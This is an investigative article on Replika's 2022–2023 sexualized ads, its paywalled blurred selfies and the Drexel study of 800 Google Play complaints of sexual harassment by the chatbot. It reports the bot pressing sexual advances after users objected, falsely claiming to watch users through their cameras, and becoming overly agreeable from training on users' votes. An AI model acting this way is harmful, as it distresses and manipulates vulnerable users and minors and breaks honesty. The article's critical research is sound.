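# Replika's sexualized advertising and user complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, 2022–2023

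## What Replika was and how it worked before the advertising campaign

Replika is a chatbot app in which each user talks to one customizable AI companion, also called "a Replika". It was developed by Luka, a US company then led by its founder, Eugenia Kuyda. In 2022 Luka began advertising the app on social media with erotic role-play and "NSFW" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual) pictures. In Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023), users complained that the bot was making unwanted sexual advances. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered what amounted to a block on the app, and Luka removed erotic role-play the same month. Researchers still study the episode because it left a large public record of people accusing a chatbot of sexual harassment. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) found 800 such complaints among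 the app's Google Play reviews.

### Origin and positioning

Kuyda began experimenting with chatbots in 2012, years before language models could hold a conversation. Her team tested one early product, a bank assistant, in smaller Russian towns. In the February 2023 podcast episode *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, from The Cognitive Revolution, she recalled a woman in a glass factory who cried because no one else talked to her the way the bot did. Luka's other early bots had two or three users on a good day. Kuyda then asked her employees to rank a week of their own conversations from 1 (they would pay to avoid it) to 10 (they would pay to have it). Calls to the cable company and restaurants ranked lowest, while talks with friends, loved ones and strangers on planes ranked highest. She decided to build a bot for conversations like these, where talking is the whole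 purpose.

Replika's forerunner was a memorial chatbot. After a car struck and killed her friend Roman Mazurenko in Moscow, Kuyda fed her text logs with him into a neural network to make a chatbot that could imitate his writing, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Every reported that people who tried it often spoke more freely than they might have to a living friend, and that the bot was more valuable for listening than for talking.

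Luka launched Replika in 2017 as the "AI companion who cares". Vice described the early idea as a conversational mirror that would learn to talk back better the more a user talked, and might help users learn something about themselves. The app was listed in the health and fitness category of Apple's App Store. Replika engineer Fedorenko placed it in the category's top 30 in a 2021 slide deck, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), and Vice found it in the top 50 in January 2023.

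According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a later decision in the Italian case, Luka presented Replika as able to improve users' mood and emotional well-being, teach them to cope with stress, calm their anxiety and help them work toward goals such as socializing and finding love. In February 2023, however, Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that Replika was not a mental wellness tool, although Luka had built wellness activities for it with clinical psychologists from UC Berkeley. New users had to confirm that they were not in crisis. She said Luka had also moved away from much of its mental wellness advertising, to avoid attracting emotionally vulnerable people, and toward more playful messages about customizing and "leveling up" an AI.

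Many vulnerable people already used Replika. Most of the regular users Vice interviewed relied on it for their mental health, including people with social anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Tiers, settings and user numbers

On a free account, the bot could only be a friend. Replika Pro, the subscription, cost $69.99 a year in early 2023 and let the user change the relationship setting to roles such as girlfriend, boyfriend, partner or spouse. It also unlocked sexting, erotic role-play and extras such as voice calls. Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that all adult content had been restricted to paying subscribers, but complaints from users with free accounts cast doubt on this.

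Published user numbers differ by a factor of five, mostly because they count different things. Fedorenko reported more than 10 million registered users in 2021, and more than 10 million messages a day. In January 2023, Vice reported 10 million downloads on Android alone. In March 2023, Reuters reporter Anna Tong cited a company figure of 2 million "total users", of whom 250,000 paid, in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) also cited company figures, giving 2 million active users and 500,000 paying users in July.

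The "total" in Tong's article probably means active users, as in Kahn's, rather than everyone who ever signed up, since the number of registered users was already five times as high in 2021. If so, one in eight active users paid in March and one in four in July. Neither journalist explained the increase. By either figure, most active users had free accounts, which meant their Replika was supposed to be a friend.

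Kuyda said Replika averaged about 100 messages per active user per day, a number she said she was not proud of. She described the largest age group as 18 to 25. The app had grown fastest early in the pandemic. According to Every, it added half a million users in April 2020.

### How the app produced a reply

At launch, scripts and retrieval supplied about 90% of the conversation, Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution. In retrieval, a model picked the most suitable reply from a bank of prewritten lines, which she put at about 100,000. Early generative models supplied the other 10%, and they worked so poorly that she compared them to a randomizer. By February 2023, generative models produced 90% of what users read. Kuyda said this shift was one reason the company found it harder to control, or even understand, what the bot was telling people.

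Fedorenko documented the middle of that change. In 2020 Luka joined the beta test of a paid service that let outside companies use GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so the engineers had to format each chat as an unfinished text. They began with a sentence announcing a dialogue between two people, added the messages so far in order, stopped where the companion's next message should begin, and used GPT-3's continuation as the reply.

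The replies were excellent, in Fedorenko's judgment, but Luka had to pay for them, could not experiment on the model directly and had to obey OpenAI's terms of use. (He named no particular term, so his account does not tie the move away from OpenAI to sexual content.) The engineers built a replacement in stages:

1. They took GPT-2, OpenAI's older and freely available model, and trained it further on a collection of Twitter dialogues. They tried three sizes, from 117 million to 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.
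2. They tested each version offline, by how well it predicted the replies in a set of sample conversations, and with live users, by the share of its messages that got an upvote.
3. They went back to the replies GPT-3 had given Replika users, kept the ones users had upvoted, and trained GPT-2 on those.
4. They moved to the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and repeated the training on upvoted replies.

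Fedorenko concluded that the result was better than OpenAI's service, judging mainly by users' upvotes on the replies. The finished system had to handle 200 requests a second and write ten candidate replies for each.

Press accounts of the model do not match this history. Vice, citing the company's website, wrote in January 2023 that Replika used the company's "own GPT-3 model" along with scripted dialogue, and PC Gamer wrongly wrote that it was based on ChatGPT. GPT-3 belonged to OpenAI, and Luka had replaced it by 2021. The confusion may have arisen because Luka's engineers trained their GPT-2 with settings from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Kuyda's remarks also support Fedorenko. In February 2023 she called the existing model small by current standards, said Luka had only just begun to test GPT-3 as an option for new users, and announced a move to models of 6 billion and then 20 billion parameters.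 The bot that users complained about in January 2023 was therefore most likely still a descendant of GPT-2, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3.

*Creating a safe Replika experience*, an undated blog post by the Replika team, describes other software used alongside the language model. The post mentions ChatGPT, so it dates from the end of November 2022 or later. A classifier sorted every message, from the user or the bot, into one of five groups: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. Replika answered mentions of self-harm with carefully chosen prewritten replies. For other messages, the label helped the system judge the context and generate a suitable reply, "depending on various factors such as the user's relationship with their Replika". The friend setting, which only subscribers could change, was therefore one input among several and a weaker barrier than a user might expect.

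### How users' feedback trained the model

Users could give any message a thumbs up or down, or label it "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive". During a session, the app also asked how the conversation made them feel, and they could answer happy, neutral or sad.

In a letter of 8 May 2023, Luka told the Garante that it used conversations and user feedback for two separate purposes. The first was replying to individual users. The model read the latest messages in the user's conversation, and the company could also store profile details, topics and interests. The second was improving the model for everyone, for which Luka used reactions, satisfaction ratings and "snippets", short pieces of conversation that showed what a user had been reacting to. It removed names, addresses and other identifiers from the snippets, shuffled them at random and labeled them. It then used them to evaluate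 the model, find patterns and develop filters against inappropriate output. Luka maintained that the material could no longer identify anyone. It also told the regulator that it used "offensive" flags to keep the model from producing similar content.

A downvote was therefore used to train a shared model and had no effect until the next round of training. Users could easily believe otherwise, because Luka promoted the app as one that learned from them. L.C. Kent, who downloaded Replika in 2021 and later deleted it, told Vice he had thought he was teaching the bot by telling it he was uncomfortable.

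The company acknowledged that training on user approval had side effects. The Replika team wrote that users tended to upvote replies that agreed with them, so the model could learn to agree too much and put likability ahead of accuracy. Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that her engineers had trained "a little bit too much" on feedback, and that the bot's messages had become short because users preferred them "shorter, sweeter".

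The same process could in principle have spread flirtation. If people who enjoyed romantic messages upvoted them, and Luka trained the shared model on those votes, the model would have become more flirtatious with everybody, including people who wanted a friend. Vice suggested something similar, writing that chatbots often learn from how all their users treat them. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the podcast, asked Kuyda whether erotic use changed the bot's behavior for other users through the data. She replied that different kinds of users needed separate products, but did not address the data. Luka has published no figures on how often romantic messages won upvotes, so the mechanism remains plausible but unproven.

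### Romance and sex before 2022

According to Kuyda, users initiated the romance. Some took their conversations past flirting, kissing and hugging, and Luka's first reaction, around 2018, was to forbid it. Users then wrote in to explain that they had disabilities that kept them from dating, had lost a partner and were not ready for another person, or were in unhappy relationships. The Decoder also reported that feedback about loneliness and sadness changed the company's mind. Kuyda said Luka decided to allow the behavior well before it charged for the app, and never built any feature for it.

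The last claim is hard to reconcile with the subscription. By 2020 Luka had added relationship settings to the app, and a romantic partner became a paid feature. In February 2023 Kuyda estimated that about 40% of users wanted one, which she said had surprised her female-led company. But Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that sexting and role-play were part of the business model, and that the company emphasized them more once it saw they could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex. Rodichev had worked there for seven years, but by then he ran a rival chatbot company.

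Some users' relationships with their Replikas became romantic or sexual without any advertising to prompt them. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, turned to Replika when the pandemic closed his business. He and his companion, Lily Rose, began as friends, progressed to romance and then pornographic role-play, and eventually "married" in the app. A writer for Dazed who paid £27 and tried sexual role-play with a Replika called Brad compared it to writing erotic fiction and having it handed straight back.

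Unlike those users, others had not chosen romance, and their complaints also began early. In March 2022, Fortune mentioned users whose companions were "hitting on them", and Vice traced complaints of unwanted sexual pursuit to almost two years before January 2023, before the sexual ads began.

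## The sexual advertising and the paid selfies, 2022 to early 2023

### The ads

Luka marketed Replika as a girlfriend before it advertised sexual pictures. Know Your Meme's entry *AI Companionship* dates the "AI girlfriend" ads to late 2021. One example from Instagram presented a Replika as better than a girlfriend because it was always there to talk, actually listened and learned new things. The ad had no sexual content, and its caption invited people to chat for free. Replika ads were also on TikTok by then. Splice Today's *The Rise of Replika* (January 2022) describes how its writer first saw one there soon after TikTok had begun filling his feed with "thirst traps", videos meant to arouse.

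Vice reported in January 2023 that Luka had started running openly sexual ads within the past year on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok. A PC Gamer reporter who saw the ads in late 2022 quoted them as offering "NSFW pics", "chat on ANY topic" and "hot roleplay". He assumed they were for a junk app and muted the account.

Both publications mentioned ads drawn in the style of Wojak, a crude, usually miserable cartoon man who appears in many internet memes. Vice noted that the style was popular on image boards such as 4chan and associated with gamers and "incels", men who resent their lack of sexual partners. Every noted that Luka's website called Replika an "empathetic friend", while its paid ads on Twitter and TikTok offered lonely men an AI girlfriend.

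Other descriptions of the ads rely on users' screenshots. Know Your Meme reproduced one from a person who called it the saddest ad they had ever seen on YouTube. The ad offered an AI girlfriend with role-play and flirting, voice messages, video calls and "NSFW pics from her", and ended with the app's official name, "Replika: My AI Friend". It probably dates from about September 2022 or later, because Replikas could not send selfies before then, though Know Your Meme groups it with ads from late 2021. The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* printed another screenshot from Reddit, of an ad for flirting and role-play, and attributed it to Replika users. By February 2023 users were collecting such images as proof of what Luka had offered them.

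These screenshots closely match what the PC Gamer reporter saw for himself, and Kuyda later confirmed that Luka had advertised "NSFW" pictures, so the wording is well established even though screenshots can be faked. It is much less clear how many people saw the ads and exactly when each one ran.

### The spicy selfies

The pictures in the ads were a new feature. Namvarpour and colleagues dated it from users' log of app updates. According to the log, Replikas began sending selfies around September 2022, and at first only female avatars could send erotic ones. Male avatars could do so from December. But Vice's reporter could not get any from a male Replika for the January article, and other users had noticed the same problem. Luka may have released the update gradually, or the reporter may have tried too early.

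Users called the sexual pictures "spicy selfies", but they did not show the user's own companion. People could spend a long time choosing their Replika's face, hair and clothes, but the pictures matched only its skin color. They showed very thin women with large breasts, in lingerie and without faces. One Reddit user traced them to a database of illustrations with values for skin color and pose, which suggests that the app picked the nearest match from a fixed stock. The lingerie was there to avoid nudity, since Apple can remove apps that contain it from its App Store.

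The feature worked poorly even for people who wanted it. After Vice's reporter subscribed and chose the girlfriend setting, the bot sent sexual pictures without being asked. When the reporter asked for more, it replied that it would send them "in a few minutes", but hours passed without any arriving. The next day it sent a picture of a toad holding someone's hand. It later offered a spicy selfie or a normal one, and when the reporter requested a picture with a face, it sent a close-up of breasts. The software that wrote the messages seems to have had little connection to the software that chose the pictures.

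### From free chat to payment

People with free accounts could encounter the selfies as a sales pitch. In the Google Play reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues analyzed, users commonly described the bot turning the conversation romantic or sexual, sometimes when they had shown no interest, and then sending a photo that was blurred but still recognizable as a nude or underwear shot. The app would then offer them the paid subscription.

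One reviewer wrote that the app invited them to view blurred lingerie pictures because their AI "missed" them, only six messages after they met. Another wrote that the bot offered a $110 subscription for its nudes without even greeting them first. The study does not date that review, so the price, well above the $69.99 of early 2023, may come from another period or plan. The researchers reworded the reviews to protect the writers' privacy, so the details are more reliable than the exact phrasing.

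The blurred pictures are stronger evidence of Luka's intent than the flirting is. Luka's developers had to build the steps that blurred a stock picture, withheld the clear version and opened a payment screen, because a model that only writes text cannot do those things. A language model trained on users' votes could have started flirting without anyone at the company planning it.

The reviews do not show whether Luka also planned the flirting that came before the picture. A message about missing someone, sent after six exchanges, looks like a prewritten line attached to a sales prompt, and Replika did use scripted dialogue. But the small model behind the bot also generated a lot of nonsense, and reviewers could not tell whether a message was scripted or generated.

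PC Gamer's reporting supports part of the reviewers' account. Its reporter tried the app in early 2023, after Luka had removed erotic role-play, and wrote that the app still quickly prompted new users to pay for romantic selfies.

### What users thought of the campaign

Some of the sharpest criticism came from regular users who liked Replika. Wil Onishi, who had used it for two years to ease his depression, told Vice that the push toward sex was a mistake. He found the selfies sexist and badly made, and thought that limiting them to subscribers showed the company's motive: "They want money." He accepted that Luka needed an income but thought making sex a main feature was risky. Another user had grown attached to his Replika over a year, much as a reader might to a character in a novel. He said the marketing felt as if "someone you care about is being exploited", and that it gave outsiders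 the impression that the app was only for sex.

The selfies disappointed even a user in the ads' target audience, who had bought Pro purely for role-play and sexting and had no objection to selling sex. The user thought the role-play was "pretty decent" but that Luka had rushed the selfies, and would have preferred a faster app and a bot with a better memory.

Reviewers on Google Play were harsher. Some called the app pornography disguised as a chat service, and several compared the bot to a prostitute because it asked for money before continuing a sexual conversation it had started. Others accused the developers of profiting from people's need for love and attention. The criticism lasted well beyond the campaign. *Replika* (2024), a privacy review by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, noted that people had called the marketing "cringe at best, and predatory at worst" because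 it seemed to focus on lonely men.

These accounts don't measure opinion among users as a whole. Vice interviewed people with views on the change, the study selected negative reviews, and subscribers who signed up for the pictures and were happy with them had little reason to comment.

### The dispute over intent

Luka had to explain the ads after it removed erotic role-play in February 2023, because users cited them as evidence that the company had sold the feature. A public relations representative told PC Gamer that Luka had run one ad "that focused on romance" for less than two weeks, had withdrawn it, and would not run it again.

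Kuyda gave Tong a somewhat different account in March. She said that Luka had briefly run ads for "NSFW" pictures to go with a short-lived experiment in sending users "hot selfies". She did not regard the pictures as sexual, because the Replikas were not fully naked. She said most of the company's ads presented Replika as a helpful friend. "We never promised any adult content," she said, adding that users had learned to reach unfiltered conversations the app "wasn't originally built for". She was responding to Rodichev, the former head of AI, who saw sexual content as part of the business model.

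The claim about a single ad does not fit the evidence. PC Gamer's reporter saw a campaign that used several meme formats, Vice found ads on more than one platform, and Kuyda spoke of "ads". The representative may have meant one particular ad, but PC Gamer's reporter thought the statement played down both the number of ads and their reach. The two-week limit is harder to check because no journalist recorded when each ad started and stopped.

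The selfie feature also seems to have been more than a short experiment. If the users' log is right, it began around September 2022, at least three months before Vice tested it for its January article. Luka extended it to male avatars in December, which it probably would not have done if it were about to end a trial. After removing erotic role-play, the company still used romantic selfies to sell subscriptions.

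Kuyda's argument about nakedness depends on a narrow definition of sexual content. Apple's rules made fully naked pictures impractical from the start, so their absence is weak evidence of what Luka was trying to sell. Luka also chose the label "NSFW" for its own ads, which customers would almost certainly have understood to mean sexual.

She may well be right that most ads were about friendship. One woman told Vice that she had downloaded Replika after seeing it advertised as a companion she could talk to without fear of judgment. But Know Your Meme's *Replika AI Shuts Down Erotic Role Play, Community Shares Suicide Prevention Resources* (2023) described erotic role-play as one of the app's "most advertised" features, though it gave no count of ads. Even if most ads were about friendship, Replika still made the promises in the others.

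The broadest denial, that Luka never promised adult content, is also the weakest. "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay" were promises of adult content, and people who subscribed because of them had good reason to expect it. Luka also later assured the Garante that only paying subscribers could get adult content, which means it was selling that content.

Kuyda's other remarks suggest that Luka knew what its customers wanted. She said that most paying subscribers had a romantic relationship with their Replika, while she thought 40% of all users wanted one. She also said that ads with female avatars won more subscribers than ads with male ones. Kuyda told Tong that she wanted to go no further than "PG-13 romance", roughly what a film for teenagers could show. But Luka sold romance and erotic role-play in the same subscription, so it had a clear financial reason to promote both.

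Rodichev was by then a competitor with something to gain from embarrassing his former employer, but his account fits the ads and payment screens better than Kuyda's does. The two accounts also conflict less than the quarrel suggests, because Kuyda was describing what Luka had originally built, and Rodichev what it did after noticing that sexual content brought in subscriptions. PC Gamer's reporter found it believable that Kuyda had never meant to make a tool for erotic role-play, given that the app began as a memorial to a friend. He found it harder to understand why such a hands-on founder would let her company advertise one. Most likely, Luka did not set out to sell sex but was doing so deliberately by late 2022.

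### The 2025 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 28 January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Luka. According to Encode, the three advocacy groups accused the company of unfair and deceptive trade practices.

Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) summarizes a complaint in which sexual advertising was not the main subject. The complaint begins with ads that offered vulnerable people therapeutic and emotional benefits without clinical evidence. Other ads made unsupported claims about language teaching and financial coaching. The groups alleged that Luka misstated scientific research and invented testimonials, attaching real people's social media handles to make them look genuine. They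 also alleged that several ads addressed teenagers, although the app was officially for adults. If they are right, Luka had not stopped marketing Replika for mental health, although Kuyda had suggested in February 2023 that it had.

In the part of their complaint about the app's design, the groups alleged that a bot would send a blurred "romantic" image and that clicking on it opened an offer of the premium version (Chow, 2025, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*). Google Play reviewers had described the same sequence. The groups also said that bots brought up the paid version during especially emotional or sexual moments in a conversation. Sam Hiner, who directs the Young People's Alliance, called the bots' early displays of intimacy "love-bombing" meant to get users hooked. Luka did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

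These remain allegations, and the FTC does not have to act on such a request. Chow thought the agency's response was hard to predict because its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had generally favored deregulation. In a 2024 opinion, Ferguson argued that regulators should not consider the emotional harm that targeted ads might cause.

Under Ferguson, the FTC opened a wider inquiry into AI companions. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), based on a resolution of 10 September 2025, required seven companies to answer questions about their advertising, safety and handling of data. They included Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, but not Luka. By early December 2026, the FTC had not announced a case against Luka over the complaint.

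## The complaints of unwanted sexual advances

### The Vice report

The bot's behavior became news on 12 January 2023, two years before the complaint to the FTC, when Vice published an article by Samantha Cole. Cole found that most of the app's reviews in the App Store were positive, but dozens of people had given it one star because it flirted too aggressively or sent sexual messages they wished they could turn off. "My ai sexually harassed me :(" one person wrote. Another complained that the bot had "told me they had pics of me". A reviewer who claimed to be a minor also reported sexual messages. Many of the one-star reviews dated from that January, though people had made similar complaints before.

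L.C. Kent gave Cole a longer account. His Replika insisted that it could see he was naked, told him how attracted it was to him and said it was mad that he had a boyfriend. Kent did not know that a direct command could stop the bot, so he objected in ordinary conversation, which seemed to him to make its replies more uncomfortable. Before that, he had valued Replika as a place to vent his darker humor on bad days without anyone calling the police to check on him. He wanted Luka to label sexual content clearly, let people opt in to it, and add reporting tools that took effect sooner, but not to ban such content.

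"S", a Reddit user and rape survivor, found that talking to her Replika helped with her depression. But one day it told her that it had dreamed of raping her and wanted to do it, and its messages turned violent. Other users on Replika's Reddit forum supported her. She created a second, nonsexual Replika on a free account while she tried to train the first to be kinder. This worked well enough that she later tried a sexual role-play, which was gentle in a way that sex in her own life had never been. She still thought that sexual content "shouldn't be a default thing", because she was not the only survivor using the app. Neither she nor Kent objected to erotic role-play for people who wanted it.

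Cole also tested the app herself for about a month. On a free account, with the relationship fixed at friend, the bot flirted aggressively and asked several times for romantic role-play, including a "hug with a happy ending". This is stronger evidence of unwanted advances than the unprompted pictures she received after paying for the girlfriend setting, because the friend setting did not invite romance. Cole showed that the friend setting failed to prevent this behavior, though one tester cannot show how common it was. Luka and Kuyda did not return her requests for comment.

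Jezebel and *AI Chatbot ‘Replika’ Morphed from Supportive Pal to Possessive Perv* (Los Angeles Magazine, 2023) retold the story without new evidence. Futurism's only new material came from that week's reviews, some by people who said the free version had turned sexual.

### The Drexel study

The largest body of evidence comes from Namvarpour and colleagues, three information scientists at Drexel University in Philadelphia. They collected 154,315 English reviews posted on the US version of Google Play between September 2017 and October 2023. Cole appears to have read reviews in Apple's store, so the two sets probably overlap little.

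The researchers first dropped reviews shorter than six tokens (words or pieces of words), which gave too little context, and those longer than 68, which would have made labeling more expensive. This removed 51,730 reviews. They then used software that classifies text by tone to pick out 35,105 negative reviews.

To find relevant complaints, the researchers defined online sexual harassment as unwanted sexual behavior, through any digital content, that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Two people labeled 500 reviews using this definition and agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then had two OpenAI models label the same reviews and measured each model's agreement with the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.837 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.799. Because GPT-4 cost much more, the researchers used GPT-3.5 on the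 full set. It flagged 1,040 reviews. The human annotators read them all, rejected 240 as false alarms and kept 800.

The team sorted the 800 by what the reviewers described. A review could count in more than one category.

| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual pictures, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
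| A romantic or sexual approach used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety controls that did not work | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual talk unusually early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

Many reviews were only a line long, which is why the last category is the largest. Among the 483 that gave usable detail, more than a third described advances that continued after the user objected, for example by saying "no" or "stop", mentioning a partner or downvoting message after message.

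Users complained of unwanted sexual advances whether or not they had chosen a romantic relationship setting. One subscriber picked "brother" specifically so that the bot would not hit on them, but it did anyway. Another paid for the romantic partner setting and complained that the bot assaulted them in role-play.

Some of the most frightened reviewers believed that the bot was watching them after it claimed to see them through the phone's camera or to have recorded a video. Kent and one of the App Store reviewers had described much the same thing. The researchers attribute these claims to hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false statements. The claims still caused distress, and one reviewer reported panic attacks and sleepless nights. Other reviewers concluded that Luka's employees were typing the messages. The reviews are therefore more reliable as evidence of what appeared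 on users' screens than of what caused it.

In 21 reviews, the writers identified themselves as minors, though the researchers could not verify their ages. These writers expressed disgust more often than fear, and some reviewers reported that the sexual behavior continued after the bot was told the user was underage.

### What 800 complaints amount to

The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of all the reviews collected and 2.3% of the negative ones. Calculating a rate of harassment would require the number of people who used the app, and most users never write a review. Reviewers are self-selected, and Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that bad experiences may be overrepresented. But the count also omits people who received an unwanted advance and deleted the app without writing a review.

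The figure of 800 is best read as a minimum for the complaints in this set of Google Play reviews. The length limits removed a third of the reviews before anyone looked at their content, including the longest and probably most detailed ones. The tone filter could also have removed reviews that praised the app but asked for the flirting to stop. The annotators checked every review that GPT-3.5 flagged and removed the false positives, but apart from the initial 500, they did not check the reviews it passed over, so any complaints it missed there were not counted.

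Drexel University's press release on the work, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, leaves out these limits. It reports shares of complaints as shares of "users", so 22% of users appear to have met with persistent advances. The correct figure is 22% of 800 complaints. The release also dates the photo feature to 2023, whereas the paper dates it to September 2022.

Complaints of harassment ranged from 0% to 2.97% of each month's reviews. The paper's text places the peak in December 2023, two months after the data end, but this must be an error for December 2022, just before the press coverage, where the paper's timeline shows the highest share. In December 2022, roughly one review in 34 complained of sexual harassment, nearly six times the average for the whole period.

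### Related findings from other studies

Other research supports the general picture more than the particular numbers. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025), also based on Replika, lists harassment among six categories of harmful behavior by AI companions. *Uncovering Contradictions in Human-AI Interactions* (Razi and Namvarpour, 2024) found conflicts between what Google Play reviewers expected of Replika and how it behaved. But Razi and Namvarpour are two of the three researchers who wrote the later study, so their earlier paper is not independent confirmation.

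Users of other companion apps have described similar experiences. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of harms users had suffered, found that the most pervasive was sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content that they had neither started nor wanted. One participant deleted a companion on Nomi.AI, a competing app, after it spontaneously developed a sexual fetish. Another had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning. A woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) complained that her companion turned every topic into something sexual and told her that sexuality was part of its nature.

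Many chatbot users complain of too little sexual behavior. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI, a popular app for talking to fictional characters, describes a small Reddit community that was surprised or annoyed at how easily the bots steered conversations toward sex, but frustration at too little sexual behavior was far more common. Character.AI had been restricting what its bots could write, and users naturally complain about the restrictions they meet, so this difference does not count against the Replika complaints.

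*Technically Love* (2026), which covers Reddit posts about romance with AI, found complaints of both too much and too little sexual behavior. It classed 665 posts, about a fifth of the total, as describing risky or undesired behavior by the bots. That category also includes bots that expressed depression or guilt, so the figure doesn't show how common sexual advances were. Few of the people who wrote about sex thought their bot had gotten it right, and one Replika user missed a companion who was no longer "his horny self". A company will struggle to please users with such different wishes through one shared model, which is a reason to make the settings reliable.

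None of this work contradicts the findings from Google Play, and none of it repeats the analysis on the same reviews.

### Why the bot behaved this way

Researchers and journalists who studied the complaints have proposed several explanations, each of which fits some of the complaints. Outsiders cannot properly test these explanations because they do not have old versions of the model or a record of what Luka trained it on.

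Afsaneh Razi, the senior member of the Drexel team, told Drexel University that the behavior "isn't an anomaly or a malfunction" and probably came from companies training on user data without screening out harmful interactions. The paper adds that young men are Replika's main users and, according to earlier research, are more inclined to start offensive exchanges with chatbots, so a model tuned to their feedback may suit other people badly. Sexual messages are common in such data. Iconiq, which makes the chatbot Kuki, told Tong that a quarter of the more than one billion messages it had received were sexual or romantic, even though the company had designed Kuki to deflect them.

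Users' votes cannot explain every complaint of sexual harassment, because such complaints appeared on Google Play from the app's release in 2017, before Luka had trained a generative model on those votes. The original training data may also have contributed, since a model could have learned to flirt from it without any votes from Replika users. Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims* points to the more than 100 million web dialogues on which Luka trained the model.

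Namvarpour and colleagues also suspect that a change of model contributed to the unwanted advances. Around January 2021, Luka replaced GPT-3 with its own version of GPT-2, which the researchers describe as less constrained. The date fits Cole's report that complaints went back almost two years. But the researchers did not compare the two models' output, so they have only the timing and a plausible explanation to support the link.

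Luka had trained the model on several hundred example answers about subjects such as racism and sexual abuse, according to the Replika team's undated blog post. Those answers taught it how to respond when such a subject came up, but would not necessarily have taught it to avoid making advances. The message filter had separate labels for "romantic" and "unsafe". If the filter worked this way in 2022, a flirtatious message to someone who wanted a friend would not automatically have counted as a safety problem.

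The selfies almost certainly added to the complaints, because they gave the bot a new way to make advances. Harassment complaints surged when the feature arrived in September 2022 and peaked when it became available for male avatars in December. Complaints about photos were especially common in the months before February 2023. But photos accounted for only 13.2% of complaints over the whole period, so the feature explains part of the surge and few of the earlier complaints.

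The remaining explanation is that Luka deliberately used the advances to sell subscriptions. The Drexel team suggested to Live Science that the paywall created an incentive to put sexually enticing content into conversations. Luka plainly had that incentive, as the blurred pictures showed, but there is no evidence that its developers trained the language model itself to win subscriptions. A sales motive also doesn't explain why the bot made advances to subscribers who had chosen the sibling or mentor setting, since they had already paid. Character.AI's bots turned conversations sexual too, although the company told Tong that it had never supported pornographic content.

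The most likely explanation combines these causes. The model already tended to flirt because of its training, and Luka then added pictures and sales prompts that made the advances more frequent and more explicit.

Complaints peaked before Cole's article, so press coverage did not cause the peak. They also began years before the selfies and the sexual ads, so neither can have been the original cause. But the selfies and the ads arrived at about the same time, and monthly percentages cannot separate their effects. Futurism thought the ads might be connected to the bad reviews. The ads could have changed who downloaded the app, and therefore the feedback the model received, without any change to the bot's code.

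After Luka removed erotic role-play, a smaller percentage of reviews mentioned harassment. The removal probably did reduce unwanted advances, but the percentages may exaggerate by how much. PC Gamer noticed a huge spike in one-star reviews on Google Play that February, from people angry about the removal. Those reviews would have lowered the percentage that mentioned harassment even if the number of such complaints had stayed the same.

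### Whether "harassment" is the right word

Users called the chatbot's behavior harassment before researchers did. Namvarpour and colleagues then defined "AI-induced sexual harassment" as unwanted, unwelcome and inappropriate sexual behavior by an AI system that creates a hostile digital environment, violates a user's boundaries or causes emotional distress. They took three forms of it from research on harassment between people: gender harassment, such as objectifying talk; unwanted sexual attention; and sexual coercion, in which they include pressure from paywalls and persistent role-play. Other researchers have begun to use the term. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, uses it when discussing a user who had to edit a bot's output to restore boundaries that the system had not kept.

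The Drexel team defines harassment by its effect on the user, so a chatbot can harass someone without intending to. The team accepts that a bot differs from a human harasser in intent, agency and accountability. A language model has no wish to intimidate anyone and no understanding of consent, whereas people who harass others usually know that their behavior is unwelcome. The definition is broad enough to cover both a clumsy flirtation that upset someone and a threat of rape, so the 800 complaints vary widely in severity.

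Another difficulty is the difference in power, since a user can delete an app but an employee may be unable to leave an abusive boss. The researchers answer that people who depend on a companion for emotional support may put up with its advances, and they compare this to "quid pro quo" harassment, in which someone must tolerate sexual conduct to keep a benefit. Their example fits poorly, since the reviewer they quote had planned to use Replika for anxiety and ended up hating it. S's experience supports them better, because she valued the companion enough to keep working on it after it had threatened her.

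"While AI doesn't have human intent, that doesn't mean there's no accountability," Namvarpour told Live Science. He placed the responsibility on the people who design, train and release such systems. Replika told users on its website that they could "teach" the AI to behave, but he argued that people looking for emotional safety should not have to moderate it themselves. Replika did not respond to Live Science's request for comment. The paper proposes that companion bots require affirmative consent, starting sexual talk only after the user agrees and stopping as soon as the user withdraws consent. Kent had asked for something similar in 2023.

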